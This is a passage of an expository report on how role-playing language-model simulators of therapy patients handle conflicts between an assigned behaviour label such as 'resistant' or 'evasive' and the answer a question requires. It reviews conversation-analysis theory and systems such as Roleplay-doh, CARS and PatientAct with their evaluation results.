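# When a role-playing model's assigned behaviour conflicts with the answer a question requires

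## What the conflict is and how a question limits the possible replies

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can reply as a character that a developer describes in its instructions. When the character stands in for a person so that someone else can practise or be tested (for example, a patient for a trainee therapist or a witness for a law student), the model is a simulator. A simulator that is always pleasant and forthcoming isn't much use for practice, because real patients dodge questions, argue and misremember. So developers often add a behaviour label, such as "evasive" or "resistant", which names the behaviour the model must show for one turn or for the whole conversation.

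The assigned behaviour usually fits the conversation. A conflict arises when someone asks a plain question whose sensible answer wouldn't show that behaviour. For example, a therapist might ask a resistant patient for a date of birth, and simply giving the date would show no resistance. The model can give the date and drop the resistance, keep up the resistance and leave the question unanswered, or look for a reply that gives the date while still showing resistance.

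Researchers have no agreed name for this problem, so this report uses working terms. Label adherence is the degree to which a reply shows the assigned behaviour. The required answer is the kind of reply a question calls for, such as yes or no, a date, or an account of what happened. Its exact wording can vary, so "ten" and "about ten, I think" both supply it. Coherence is how well a reply fits the question just asked and the facts already established, though researchers also use the word in other senses. A priority rule is any instruction or mechanism that decides whether the label or the required answer takes precedence when they conflict.

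### What counts as a reply

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk, have a precise account of why people feel pressure to answer a question. Some turns come in pairs, such as a greeting and a return greeting, or a question and an answer. The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff, in *Sequencing in Conversational Openings* (1968), called the link between the two halves conditional relevance. Once the first half has occurred, people expect the second and notice if it doesn't come. Many things go unsaid at any moment in a conversation, but Schegloff describes only the missing half of a pair as "officially absent". Kendrick, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Sequence organization*, found that speakers pursued missing replies in all 12 languages they examined, including Mandarin and Argentine Sign Language. They stress that the rule is a norm and not a statistical regularity. People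 are free not to answer, but others will infer something from it, and a person who can't answer will often give a reason, if only "I don't know".

A question also limits what counts as an answer. Stivers and Hayashi (2010), in *Transformative answers*, point out that "Tea or coffee?" calls for one of the two, and "When did you get home last night?" calls for a time. Of the 204 English answers they counted, 82% were direct and took the form the question had set up. Another 6% were direct but took a different form, and in the remaining 12% the speaker answered a slightly altered question. For example, when a friend asked one man whether Boston was close to New York, he said it was about four hours by car. A reply can also fit a question without containing the required answer, which matters a good deal for evasive characters. Manrique and Enfield (2015), in *Suspending the next turn as a form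 of repair initiation*, give the case of "What time is it?", where the preferred response is something like "9 o'clock", but "Sorry, I don't have a watch" is also adequate.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained the same limit in terms of reason. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that talk is mostly a joint effort and that some moves are unsuitable at each stage of it. One of his maxims for the cooperative speaker, the maxim of relation, is "Be relevant". In his example, someone mixing a cake doesn't expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be welcome later. Grice admitted that the maxim's short wording hides hard problems, such as what kinds of relevance there are and how people legitimately change the subject. But the maxim does rule out answering a question about sleep with a remark about the car park.

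Grice's maxims of quantity, quality and relation concern what a speaker says, and his maxims of manner concern how the speaker says it. Behaviour labels divide in roughly the same way. A manner label, such as hostility, describes how something is said and can accompany almost any answer. A content label, such as evasion or a false belief, describes what is said or withheld and can rule out the required answer. The match with Grice is only partial, because his maxims of manner are about being clear, brief and orderly, and he put politeness in a separate group of social rules.

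### One question under two labels

In an invented case, a simulated patient is labelled "resistant", and the clinician asks, "What time did you go to bed last night?" The required answer is a time.

The patient might say, "About half past eleven." That reply is coherent, but anyone who read it on its own would think the patient was cooperative. Or the patient might say, "I don't see what business that is of yours." This makes the resistance plain but gives the clinician nothing to write down. If the patient answers every question this way, a trainee can't practise taking a sleep history.

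Or the patient might say, "Half past eleven. You people asked me that last week and it did me no good then either." This gives the clinician the time and still shows resistance. The sociologist Steven Clayman found real speakers doing this in *Answers and evasions* (2001), a study of more than 100 broadcast news interviews. Some interviewees answered by repeating the whole frame of the question word for word, which is a full answer but can sound so exaggeratedly correct that it hints at hostility. A patient doing the same would say, "The time at which I went to bed last night was half past eleven." The patient can also delay the answer over several turns. In one of Schegloff's examples, the first reply to "Have you seen Jim yet?" is "Oh is he in town?", and the answer follows once that side question is settled. A resistant patient can likewise demand to know why the clinician is asking, and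 then give the time.

All this assumes that "resistant" describes a tone. If the developer's instructions define it as refusing to give information, it describes the reply's content, and the resentful answer no longer satisfies it. The word alone doesn't show which meaning the developer intended.

If the same patient is labelled "evasive", "About half past eleven" again drops the behaviour, while "Is it always this cold in here?" keeps it but gives no answer. Saying "half past eleven" in a shifty voice doesn't combine the two, because a precise time is precise in any voice. A long run-up to the answer doesn't either, because the reply is no longer evasive once the answer is given. Clayman found that interviewers may hear a roundabout answer as evasion while it is under way, and may even cut in, but that they generally accept it once it is complete.

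A list of the ways people sidestep questions makes the remaining replies easier to see. SemEval is a series of shared tasks in which teams build systems to analyse the same language data, and one of its 2026 tasks covered evasion in US presidential interviews from 2006 to 2023. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes the task's scheme, which has nine types of reply in three tiers of clarity. The patient's lines below are invented to fit the one-line definitions in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026).

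| Type of reply | Tier | What the patient might say |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Clear reply | "Half past eleven." |
| Implicit | Ambivalent | "The half-eleven news was just starting." |
| General | Ambivalent | "Late." |
| Partial | Ambivalent | "The first time, about nine." |
| Dodging | Ambivalent | "Is it always this cold in here?" |
| Deflection | Ambivalent | "Bed isn't the trouble, it's next door's dog." |
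| Declining to answer | Clear non-reply | "I'd rather not go into that." |
| Claiming ignorance | Clear non-reply | "I didn't look at the clock." |
| Asking for clarification | Clear non-reply | "Do you mean lay down, or fell asleep?" |

The resentful patient could use the top row and add a complaint, but the evasive patient can't use that row. Of the remaining replies, only the implicit one lets the clinician work out the time, while "late" and "the first time, about nine" give only part of that information. The other five give no time, though several fit the question well. For example, "I didn't look at the clock" is like saying you don't have a watch when someone asks the time. An evasive simulator can therefore stay coherent over many turns without ever giving a required answer.

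Whether a reply can both answer a question and evade it depends partly on what "evasive" means. Clayman keeps the word for replies that the people in the interview themselves treat as inadequate, and uses "resist" or "sidestep" more broadly. On that strict definition, no adequate answer can be evasive. On the looser reading, which is probably the one most prompt writers have in mind, an implicit or general reply can do both until the next question asks for more detail. For example, "late" is no longer enough once the questioner asks "Before midnight or after?" Stivers and Hayashi reproduce a television interview in which Ed Bradley presses the American official John Deutch in this way. Deutch has said there was no "widespread use" of chemical agents against US troops in the Gulf. Bradley asks about any use, and Deutch denies any "offensive use". Bradley asks whether the troops were exposed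 in any way, and Deutch doubts that they were exposed in any "widespread way". Finding a new qualification each time takes skill, and a simulated witness needs the same skill when a lawyer demands a direct answer.

A false belief limits the reply differently. A patient who sincerely believes that he never sleeps has no bedtime to give, whatever his tone. He could honestly and directly reply, "I didn't go to bed," but that would correct the question's assumption without giving a time.

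### Three senses of coherence

Suppose the patient said earlier that he had worked a night shift until six that morning. "Half past eleven" fits the question but contradicts the earlier statement. "I was at work, I told you" fits both. "The treatment of insomnia has advanced considerably in recent decades" is well written but doesn't answer the question. People use "coherence" to mean fit with the question, consistency with earlier statements, or general text quality, which are separate properties.

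Published definitions of coherence vary, as Cervone and Riccardi (2020) note in *Is this Dialogue Coherent?*. Their own measure is close to how well a turn fits the previous one, although raters also saw up to ten turns of history. At each of 1,000 points in recorded telephone conversations, raters saw seven candidates for the next turn: the real one, three from later in the same conversation and three from other conversations. They scored each candidate from 1 to 3 for how much sense it made as the next natural turn. The real turns averaged 2.6, turns from later in the same conversation 1.8, and turns from other conversations 1.4. Turns from the same conversation, which were usually near the topic, therefore scored a little higher than turns from elsewhere, but the real next turns scored much higher than both.

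That agrees with Schegloff's argument in *On the Organization of Sequences as a Source of “Coherence” in Talk-in-Interaction* that paired actions, such as a request and its reply, can hold talk together independently of its topic. In his example, a teenager called Bonnie asks Jim to lend her a gun (a BB gun, for a drama class), and he agrees some eighty lines of transcript later. In between, they discuss what kind of gun she wants, why she wants a long one, and whether she can act. The talk stays coherent as the topic changes because Jim still has to reply to the request.

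Text quality causes the most confusion. Hsu, Lin and Kao (2025) complain in *From Persona to Person* that many dialogue models are built on the assumption that fluency alone can measure coherence. They separate fluency from local coherence, the logical connection between neighbouring sentences, and from global coherence, which covers the whole dialogue. Their global coherence concerns keeping to the topic more than avoiding self-contradiction, so even this scheme doesn't exactly match the bedtime example. When a study reports a single number, such as the 0-to-100 coherence score from a judge prompt in some experiments on steering models, which of these properties it reflects depends on the prompt's wording.

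### Labels before large language models

The conflict is older than chatbots that can play a patient. Shen, Su and colleagues (2017), in *A Conditional Variational Framework for Dialog Generation*, built a small neural network that took a label as an input, and trained it on conversations from the Ubuntu corpus, where people mostly ask for help with software. In their first experiment the label marked a reply as generic or not. Generic meant that it contained a phrase from a handmade list, such as "I don't know". To produce a reply, the network first draws a hidden vector *z* from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the conversation so far and on the label *y*:

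*z* ~ N(μ(context, *y*), Σ(context, *y*))

It then generates the words one at a time from the context, *z* and *y*. The label therefore acts at both steps. When the label is fixed from outside, the network has no priority rule, meaning no step at which it could set aside a label that doesn't suit the question.

With the label fixed at "generic", 90.9% of the network's replies were generic. Volunteers judged replies to 100 sampled contexts and found 40% of the generic version's replies coherent with the conversation, against 53% for an earlier network without labels and 56% for the same network set to avoid generic replies. Grammaticality was almost the same for all three (96%, 97% and 96%), so the generic version's replies fit the conversation less well but were not worse written. Shen and colleagues explain the lower coherence by arguing that a network limited to generic replies has little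 power to take the context into account. They call their sample relatively small, and with 100 contexts a gap of 13 points is only suggestive. The score may have been as high as 40% because a generic reply can be a legitimate answer, such as "sorry i have no idea" to somebody who wanted to install a browser.

In a second experiment the label was a sentiment, and coherence didn't suffer, at 54% and 58% in the two versions. This seems to fit the distinction between manner and content, but the test was easy. The "sentiment" was a smiley or a frown that a mechanical rule added to the end of the line, so it couldn't interfere with an answer.

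Later work on persona-based dialogue gave the model a few sentences of facts about the speaker instead of a label. These facts compete with the question in much the same way as an assigned behaviour, and Hsu and colleagues describe trade-offs between persona consistency and discourse coherence. In their comparison, an earlier model called PAA had the best persona score, 15.19 against 11.87 for the best version of their own model. It also had the lowest score of any persona-based model for coherence with the user's latest message, 2.70 against 3.05 to 3.23 for the versions of their model. They found that PAA often just restated its persona sentences and ignored what the user had said. Its score for coherence with the whole dialogue, 2.93, was almost the best in the table, so that score alone would not have revealed the problem.

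Some of the trade-off may come from the persona score itself, which relies on an automatic check of whether a reply agrees with the persona. "I have two dogs" agrees with a dog owner's persona even if the question was about work. GPT-4, which Hsu and colleagues included for reference, had the highest coherence with the latest message (3.41) but a persona score of only 2.86. That could mean that it neglected its persona, or that it answered questions unrelated to its persona.

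## Roleplay-doh: checking whether a behaviour rule applies before enforcing it

*Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, describes a tool with which experienced counsellors create simulated patients for novices to practise on. Before the system enforces a behaviour rule, it checks whether the rule applies to what the therapist has just said, and it can set the rule aside if it doesn't. The explicit applicability check in patient simulation originated with this system. Shen and colleagues' network, by contrast, applied its label whatever the question. The *Roleplay-doh* results are for GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so error rates may differ for newer models.

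### How feedback becomes a rule

A counsellor writes a short description of a patient, based on someone they once found hard to help, and GPT-4 plays that patient in a text chat. The counsellor can praise, criticise or rewrite any reply. A language model then turns this feedback into a general rule, which Louie and colleagues call a principle. The counsellor can rewind the chat by one reply to see whether the rule helps.

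In Roleplay-doh's worked example, a patient worries about failing a lot of people, and the helper calls the patient a great and capable person. The patient thanks the helper and feels much better. A counsellor might object that encouragement doesn't work so quickly. The model turns this objection into a rule: "Respond to encouraging words with hesitation, doubting their significance." The rule includes both a behaviour (hesitating) and a condition (someone has offered encouragement), whereas a label such as "resistant" has no condition.

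Labels alone had little effect here. Some counsellors in the main study described the patient as "reluctant" or "not talkative", but the patient still talked freely.

### What went wrong in the pilot

Six counsellors from the online support platform 7 Cups tried early versions, which ran first on GPT-3.5 and later on GPT-4. The model received the description and the rules, but nothing checked its replies. Four of the researchers then each talked to four of the resulting patients, all played by GPT-4. They scored every reply from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the rules and suited the conversation. Of 276 replies, 55 (20%) scored 3 or lower. The figure is rough because only one person scored each reply and a 3 still meant "moderately" satisfactory.

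Louie and colleagues traced the failures to three sources. When a patient had many rules, or rules with several parts, GPT-4 sometimes failed to follow them all at once. Other replies broke no rule but were awkward in context, such as one that began with "Hi" in the middle of a conversation. GPT-4 also sometimes followed a situational rule when the situation hadn't arisen. For example, a patient meant to doubt encouragement might become hesitant when nobody had said anything encouraging.

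A misapplied rule can spoil the answer to a plain question, but the assigned behaviour and the answer don't really conflict. The counsellor didn't want the patient to hesitate at that point, so the patient can answer normally. The system only needs to recognise that the rule's condition is absent, without deciding whether the behaviour or the answer matters more.

### The repair, step by step

GPT-4 first drafts a reply from the description, the rules and the conversation so far. Two more calls to the model then check the draft. Louie and colleagues used two calls for the check because GPT-4 answered the check questions less reliably when the prompt was long.

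In the first call, GPT-4 rewrites the rules as yes/no questions, worded so that "yes" is always the desired answer. A rule to use short sentences and avoid words like "anxious" becomes two questions. A conditional rule becomes a question that keeps the condition, such as whether the therapist gave advice and, if so, whether the patient is open to it.

GPT-4 also adds up to four questions of its own about ordinary conventions of conversation, such as coherence and consistency, and about any specific faults in the draft. It must not assume anything about the patient's personality, so it can't require the patient to be grateful for the therapist's help.

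In the second call, GPT-4 answers each question with "yes", "no" or "N/A" (not applicable). If any answer is "no", it writes a new reply that should satisfy all the questions and still agree with the patient's description and the earlier conversation. Otherwise the draft is left unchanged. GPT-4 therefore criticises a reply that has already been written, whereas in *PatientAct* (Sabour, NG and colleagues, 2026) the model chooses the patient's behaviour before it drafts a reply.

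The paper illustrates the "N/A" verdict with a rule from a pilot patient, a college student with social anxiety: "Show willingness to engage in a suggested activity by affirming the proposal." In an example invented for this report, the therapist suggests a breathing exercise and the draft reply is "I don't do that stuff." The rule applies and the draft breaks it, so GPT-4 would rewrite the reply as something like "Okay, I guess we could try."

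Now suppose the therapist asks, "Who do you usually sit with in class?" and the draft is "Nobody. I sit at the back." The therapist hasn't suggested an activity, so GPT-4 chooses "N/A" and leaves the draft unchanged. If "yes" and "no" were the only options, GPT-4 might well choose "no", because the reply doesn't affirm any proposal. It would then rewrite a good answer to show enthusiasm for an activity the therapist hadn't suggested.

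The applicability check keeps the system from damaging good answers, but an "N/A" verdict doesn't fix a draft that has already misapplied the rule. If the student had answered the question about class with "Sure, I'm ready to start", the verdict would still be "N/A", which doesn't trigger a rewrite. GPT-4 would rewrite that reply only if it failed another question, such as an added one about relevance.

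### What the tests measured

In the main study, 25 counsellors each talked for 10 minutes to a simulated patient based only on a description, then spent 30 minutes with the same patient while adding rules. They created 123 rules, a median of five per patient. On seven-point scales, they rated the patient with rules higher for authenticity (6.04 against 5.24) and for reproducing the challenging aspects of the real case (5.52 against 4.52). Both versions stayed in role well. The rules didn't always work. One counsellor kept giving the same feedback because the patient's replies weren't changing, and the tool kept producing near-copies of the same rule.

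These counsellors knew which patient followed their rules, and they always met it second. As a check, Louie and colleagues asked five of them to judge transcripts of all 25 pairs in random order. The patients with rules still scored higher, but by less (0.31 points for authenticity), and the judges often disagreed about which patient was better. The judges also rated how hard each patient made it to give support. The patients without rules averaged only 2.13 out of 7, and the rules added 0.22, which was not statistically significant and is a weak result for a tool meant to recreate challenging cases.

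This study compared patients with and without rules, so it can't show how much the checking helped. To measure that, Louie and colleagues chose 40 turns from the study's logs that showed one of the three kinds of error. They generated new replies with five versions of the system, and expert counsellors ranked the replies, with three judgements per turn. The baseline was GPT-4's reply with no checking.

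On rule following, the full system beat the baseline in 35% of cases, lost in 5%, and tied in the rest. On dialogue consistency, it won 35% and lost 10%. Consistency meant agreement with the patient's description and the conversation history, which isn't quite the same as answering the question. The system's lead in overall preference was narrower, with 30% wins and 15% losses, partly because the judges sometimes preferred a reply that felt real to one that followed the rules better.

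The other three versions were ablations, meaning copies of the system with parts removed. The judges also marked replies that sounded awkward:

| Version | Awkward replies |
|---|---|
| No checking | 15% |
| One simple instruction to evaluate and rewrite | 7.5% |
| Full system without rewriting rules as questions | 7.5% |
| Full system without the added questions | 15% |
| Full system | 2.5% |

With 40 turns, the gap between 15% and 2.5% is five replies. Still, the added questions seem to matter, since the system without them did no better than one with no checking. None of the ablations removed only the "N/A" verdict, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the applicability check.

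Louie and colleagues repeated the comparison on 50 randomly chosen turns, where most drafts were already acceptable. In 34 of the 50, all five versions produced the same reply. On rule following, the full system won 14% of comparisons and lost 4%, so it seldom made an acceptable reply worse.

### When the rule applies and still clashes with the question

Suppose a counsellor writes the rule "When the therapist asks about your home life, change the subject," and the therapist asks, "Who do you live with?" The rule applies, so "N/A" would be the wrong verdict. A draft reply of "My mum and my brother" breaks the rule, so GPT-4 must rewrite it to remove the answer.

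If the draft changes the subject instead, it satisfies the rule but leaves the therapist's question unanswered. Louie and colleagues' prompt includes "Answer all questions present in the message in the response" as an example of a requirement that GPT-4 might add, but it also forbids any addition that contradicts the existing requirements. If GPT-4 follows that instruction, it can't insist on an answer, so the evasive reply stands and the counsellor's rule takes precedence over the required answer.

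GPT-4 might add the requirement anyway. No reply could then satisfy both questions, and the prompt says to return the original draft if the model can't produce a suitable new one. The final reply would then answer the question only if the draft did. So Roleplay-doh has a priority rule, but only as a side effect of an instruction that keeps the questions from contradicting each other. Louie and colleagues' tests don't separate these cases, so we don't know how reliably GPT-4 follows the instruction.

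Rules about how a patient speaks cause less trouble than rules about what the patient can reveal. A patient who must sound doubtful about therapy can answer "Have you seen a counsellor before?" with "Twice. Didn't do much." This reply follows the rule and answers the question. Rewriting a response to pass every check is a sensible way to find such a reply. Many of the counsellors' rules were about manner, such as using colloquial language, but others limited what the patient could reveal. One told the patient to "provide limited information" when expressing overwhelm and doubt.

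An unconditional label such as "Be evasive" applies on every turn, so the applicability check never returns "N/A" and has no effect. A counsellor could instead write "Avoid questions about your family, but give your age and medication when asked." GPT-4 could then check whether the rule applies, but only because the counsellor had already decided which questions the character should answer.

Rules can also require an incomplete answer. In *Beyond Prompt*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted Roleplay-doh to simulate patients with cognitive impairments, as a comparison for their own method. Under one of their rules for memory problems, the patient should "omit steps or stay vague" when given a request with several parts. The check is whether the reply left something out, and the model rewrites any reply that didn't, so a complete answer counts as an error. This is reasonable for a patient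 with memory problems, but it means that checking and rewriting can remove a required answer as easily as protect one.

Zhang and colleagues ran this version on GPT-5, which also played the therapist. Human judges could name up to two impairments, and they included the right one for 68% of the conversations, the same as with a simple prompt. Roleplay-doh scored higher for authenticity, at 3.78 out of 5 against 3.32. When people played the therapist, the judges recognised the impairment more often with Roleplay-doh (70% against 60%). None of these scores directly measures whether a reply fit the question.

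Researchers outside role-play have also separated a rule's condition from its content. *AGENTIF* (2025), a test of how well models follow instructions as agents, splits a conditional instruction into a yes/no question about the condition and a rule to enforce if the answer is yes. *Harness-IF* (2026) includes a "not applicable" verdict in its scoring of coding agents.

*Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes that when instructions both apply but seem to conflict, the model should write another instruction to reconcile them. For example, it might reconcile "be concise" and "provide detailed explanations" with an instruction to use precise language and keep all the necessary details. The same approach could help a model play a patient who is both hostile and informative, but not one who must both state a date and conceal it.

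### Later versions and tests

*PatientHub* (Sabour, NG and Huang, 2026) presents a software package of 16 patient simulators, including Roleplay-doh. According to the package's documentation page, *RoleplayDoh*, this version picks one rule at random on each turn and checks the draft against it. This avoids overloading the model, but a relevant rule may go unchecked. Two of the sample rules for one patient also conflict. When discussing personal struggles, the patient should be concise under one rule and give more detail under the other. An applicability check can't choose between them because they have the same condition. Picking one rule at random avoids checking a draft against both, but the patient may be terse on one turn and expansive on the next.

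Sabour and colleagues also added self-evaluation and rewriting to a different simulator, PATIENT-Ψ. With an ordinary therapist, an LLM judge's score for appropriate resistance rose from 2.44 to 3.22 out of 5, while the score for avoiding contradictions between turns fell from 4.02 to 3.86. The cost per session rose from 5 to 15 cents. The new version also estimated how much the patient trusted the therapist, so the rewriting may not have caused the higher resistance score.

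*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable comparison. It ran Roleplay-doh and PATIENT-Ψ on seven newer models and measured how closely the simulated patients resembled people in acted or crowdsourced conversations about depression. Roleplay-doh scored lower than PATIENT-Ψ on six of the models and about the same on the seventh. Patients from both systems also wrote far longer messages than the people did, averaging between 64 and 319 words depending on the setup, compared with 18. The scores measured the whole system's realism through features such as message length, vocabulary and emotional tone, not whether a patient followed its rules or answered the question.

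Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, had 94 novice counsellors practise with some of the simulated patients from the first study, now running on GPT-4o. Novices who practised without feedback made fewer inappropriate suggestions afterwards but became less empathetic. The researchers think the patients' behaviour may explain both changes. The patients consistently doubted suggestions, which discouraged the novices from making them, but reacted the same way whether or not the novice showed empathy. Novices who also received AI feedback on their messages didn't become less empathetic.

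## Simulated therapy clients: prompts that favour the question and prompts that favour the behaviour

Roleplay-doh resolves conflicts between an applicable rule and the question only by accident. Several other simulators of therapy clients have more deliberate priority rules. They are easy to compare because they share a setting and most use the same label, "resistance", so they differ mainly in what the client does when a question conflicts with the assigned behaviour.

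### Change talk, if the moment suits it

In *KMI*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write 1,000 Korean dialogues as training data for counselling chatbots. The dialogues follow motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people who are unsure about changing something, such as their drinking. GPT-4 plays the therapist and the client in alternate turns, and each client's worries come from a post on a Korean counselling website.

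Kim and colleagues want the client to produce change talk, meaning statements that point towards a particular change. The prompt defines it and gives four textbook examples, covering desire, ability, reasons and need. But the model should produce change talk only if the conversation has made the client willing to change and such talk suits the dialogue at that point.

Suppose the therapist asks, "How long have you had trouble sleeping?" A client with an unconditional label might say, "I really want to sort my life out," which shows the behaviour but doesn't answer the question. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, the question takes precedence, so the client can say "About two years" and leave the change talk for later.

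The same model judges what is suitable and writes the reply, and no separate step records its decision. If a client never produces change talk, a reader can't tell whether the right moment never came or the model didn't follow the instruction.

The dialogues are also a weak test of the rule. Closed questions, which allow only yes, no or a narrow range of answers, make up about 1% of the therapist's labelled turns. Complex reflections, in which the therapist rephrases the client's words and adds some meaning, make up 36%. The client can respond to a remark such as "So part of you misses the way things were" with almost any reply, including change talk.

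The therapist in the same dialogues has a much stricter label than the client. A small model, trained on transcripts labelled by experts, uses the last six utterances to predict the three most likely types of therapist move. The system takes the first type that would not result in three moves of the same type or three questions in a row, and GPT-4 must then write a line of that type. In tests on real transcripts, the three predictions included the therapist's actual next move 71% of the time.

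Professional counsellors assessed the finished dialogues for general quality and for how well they followed the spirit of motivational interviewing. A dialogue could do well on both without containing a turn where producing change talk conflicted with answering the question.

### A resistance pattern that the story can't override

Many simulated clients stop resisting after a few turns, so a counselling model can score well just by sounding warm. In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a counselling model on harder cases. They had GPT-5.4 write 2,000 practice dialogues in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on a person's thoughts and habits. Each prompt combined a client's story with one of about 80 resistance cases they had adapted from a CBT manual.

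One instruction tells GPT-5.4 not to let the story "override the resistance pattern" in the case. For example, the story might describe a diligent accountant who loves lists, while the case describes a client who dismisses homework as pointless. Under the instruction, the accountant should dismiss the homework, whereas the model might otherwise have him agree to it because he is diligent.

This reverses KMI's priority by putting the behaviour above the context. But the rule only covers conflicts between the behaviour and the client's story, not conflicts between the behaviour and the answer a question requires. If the counsellor asks when he last tried the exercise, the accountant can answer and keep to the behaviour by saying, "Tuesday, and it was a waste of an evening." GPT-5.4 also writes the counsellor's lines in these dialogues, so it can avoid questions that the client couldn't answer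 without breaking the pattern. A simulator that talks to a real trainee can't control which questions it gets.

For live conversations, Qin and colleagues built a separate client simulator called CARS, whose prompt instead favours the question. The model first identifies the topic and checks whether it touches one of the client's beliefs about therapy, such as "If I set a goal, I'll only fail at it." If it doesn't, the client should generally follow the counsellor's guidance. If it does, the model checks the counsellor's recent behaviour. The client is likely to resist if that behaviour confirms the belief, but the model sets the belief aside if the counsellor has acted against it. This resembles Roleplay-doh's applicability check with a second condition added. The prompt's closing notes also include an instruction to "prioritize dialogue fluency and character consistency", which gives resistance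 no special priority.

In one published exchange, the client is a researcher who can't finish a piece of writing. The counsellor asks how far a particular thought has led the client to put off work. The client asks, "Do we have to use numbers?" and compares the question to the lab's output targets, but then admits to being almost unable to touch the final part. The client objects to the form of the question but still answers it. But when the counsellor asks for three goals, the client complains that this sounds like a progress report and names none.

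How often a CARS client resists depends heavily on the counsellor. Qin and colleagues paired 30 client profiles with 19 counselling models and measured the share of client turns with explicit resistance. The share was 67% with MeChat, a specialised model, 26% with GPT-5.4 and 8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With Gemini as the counsellor, clients from a different simulator, designed to be cooperative, resisted in 11% of turns, slightly more often than the CARS clients, which are meant to be resistant.

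Some of this variation is intended, because a good counsellor should meet less resistance. Qin and colleagues suspect that general-purpose models also avoid difficult subjects and so never trigger the client's beliefs. The measure misses quieter resistance, such as politely changing the subject. Even so, when the context determines whether a behaviour appears, a client who is meant to be resistant can end up not resisting.

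### PatientAct: choosing the behaviour after reading the question

Sabour and colleagues designed PatientAct partly in response to simulators with fixed conversational styles. The older simulator PATIENT-Ψ can add a style such as "resistant" to the client's prompt, and the client then resists whether the therapist is kind or dismissive. Other simulators let the client's openness or emotional state change during the session but apply it equally to every subject, whereas a real client may talk freely about bad sleep while avoiding the subject of childhood.

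Each time the therapist speaks, PatientAct goes through five steps:

1. It finds the parts of the client's history that the message touches. Each part has a minimum trust level on a scale from 1 to 4, and the client starts at 2.5. If a part needs more trust than the client has, PatientAct keeps it out of the reply, and it marks the sensitive ones as blocked.
2. The model picks one of seven emotional reactions, such as understood, challenged or scared, and rates its intensity.
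3. It picks one of eight behaviours. These include a brief response, recounting events, exploring a feeling, and resistance.
4. If it has picked resistance, it also picks one of seven forms: minimal talk, irrelevant talk, staying superficial, intellectualising, hostility, defensiveness, or agreeing without engaging.
5. It writes the reply with these choices attached to the therapist's message. Afterwards it raises or lowers the client's trust, or leaves it unchanged.

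Sabour and colleagues publish the profile of one client, Sofia, who sleeps badly. When she was 13, she tried to tell a caregiver that she felt overwhelmed, and the caregiver said she was being dramatic. Suppose a therapist asks her early in the first session, "How many hours did you sleep last night?" Sleep is an easy subject, so PatientAct blocks nothing. A neutral reaction normally leads to a brief response or an account of events, so she might say, "Four, maybe."

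If the therapist instead asks, "When you were 13, who could you talk to?", the question concerns a blocked memory, and Sofia is likely to resist. She might say, "Can we talk about something else?" A fixed "resistant" label would have applied to both questions.

Choosing the behaviour after reading the question therefore avoids many conflicts that a fixed label would create. But when the therapist asks about a blocked memory, the behaviour usually takes priority over answering, and the form of resistance affects how much of an answer the client can give. A hostile client can snap at the therapist and still answer, but irrelevant talk rules the answer out. PatientAct picks the form that best suits the client's coping habits and emotional state, with no instruction to prefer one that allows an answer. Even a hostile Sofia couldn't give a true answer about the memory, because the model that writes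 her reply doesn't have it. The model could only refuse, stay vague or make something up.

One line of the prompt can also create a conflict. It describes a client who "naturally pulls back" after two or more turns of productive talk, such as exploring a feeling. The line applies whatever the therapist has just asked, so a client could in principle become guarded when asked an easy question.

About a year before PatientAct, *Consistent Client Simulation* (2025), by Yang and colleagues, also chose an action before writing the reply. As Sabour and colleagues describe it, the system gives the client a motivation, beliefs and a level of receptivity, tracks the client's stage of change, and selects the next action from a range designed for motivational interviewing. A client in precontemplation, the earliest stage, doesn't yet intend to change and should be hard to persuade. The main difference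 from PatientAct is that the client's state applies to every subject, whereas PatientAct can treat sleep and childhood differently on consecutive turns.

Sabour and colleagues compared the two systems, along with PATIENT-Ψ and another simulator called AnnaAgent, in 40 clinical situations. GPT-4o played every client, and the same therapist model spoke to all of them for 15 turns. Three raters with a background in psychology scored each of 80 conversations without knowing which system had produced it. These were their average scores out of 5:

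| System | Consistent character | Resistance | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientAct | 4.37 | 3.82 | 4.15 |
| PATIENT-Ψ | 3.98 | 3.02 | 3.52 |
| AnnaAgent | 3.90 | 3.08 | 3.37 |
| Consistent Client Simulation | 3.57 | 3.15 | 2.83 |

Sabour and colleagues' first score, "coherence", measures whether the client seems like the same person throughout, not whether replies fit the questions. The resistance score measures how authentic the client's pushback felt. In one published case, the Consistent Client Simulation client was in precontemplation but went along with every reflection, and later filled the session with thank-yous and goodbyes. The comparison may be a little unfair to that system, since its actions suit motivational interviewing and the test therapist was told not to teach techniques or push for insight.

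An LLM judge ranked the systems differently. It gave Consistent Client Simulation the best resistance score, 3.83 against 3.25 for PatientAct, perhaps because that system's resistance follows a clearer pattern that is easier for a model to recognise. The judge's scores for character, pace of disclosure and resistance correlated only weakly with the human scores, between 0.09 and 0.29.

Sabour and colleagues removed parts of PatientAct one at a time to find out which mattered. The human score for resistance fell from 3.82 to 2.98 without the choice of reaction, behaviour and form of resistance, or to 2.78 when they put the client's whole history in the prompt. So withholding facts from the model did at least as much to make resistance convincing as choosing a behaviour in advance. The LLM judge, though, scored the version without the chosen behaviour higher on all five of its measures, which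 is another reason not to rely on the judge here.

The test therapist had to follow the client's lead and respect any refusal. That is reasonable in a first therapy session, but it gave the therapist no reason to ask a blocked question twice. The experiment shows that people find PatientAct's resistance believable when nobody presses the client for an answer.

### ALLY: a different rule for each state

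In PatientAct, the subject of the question largely decides whether the client will answer it. Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, make it depend mainly on how the counsellor has treated the client. Their system, ALLY, tracks the working alliance, which is the agreement between client and counsellor about goals and tasks, together with the bond between them. They call a strain on the alliance a rupture. The alliance has four possible states, hidden from the model that plays the counsellor, and each gives the client a different instruction:

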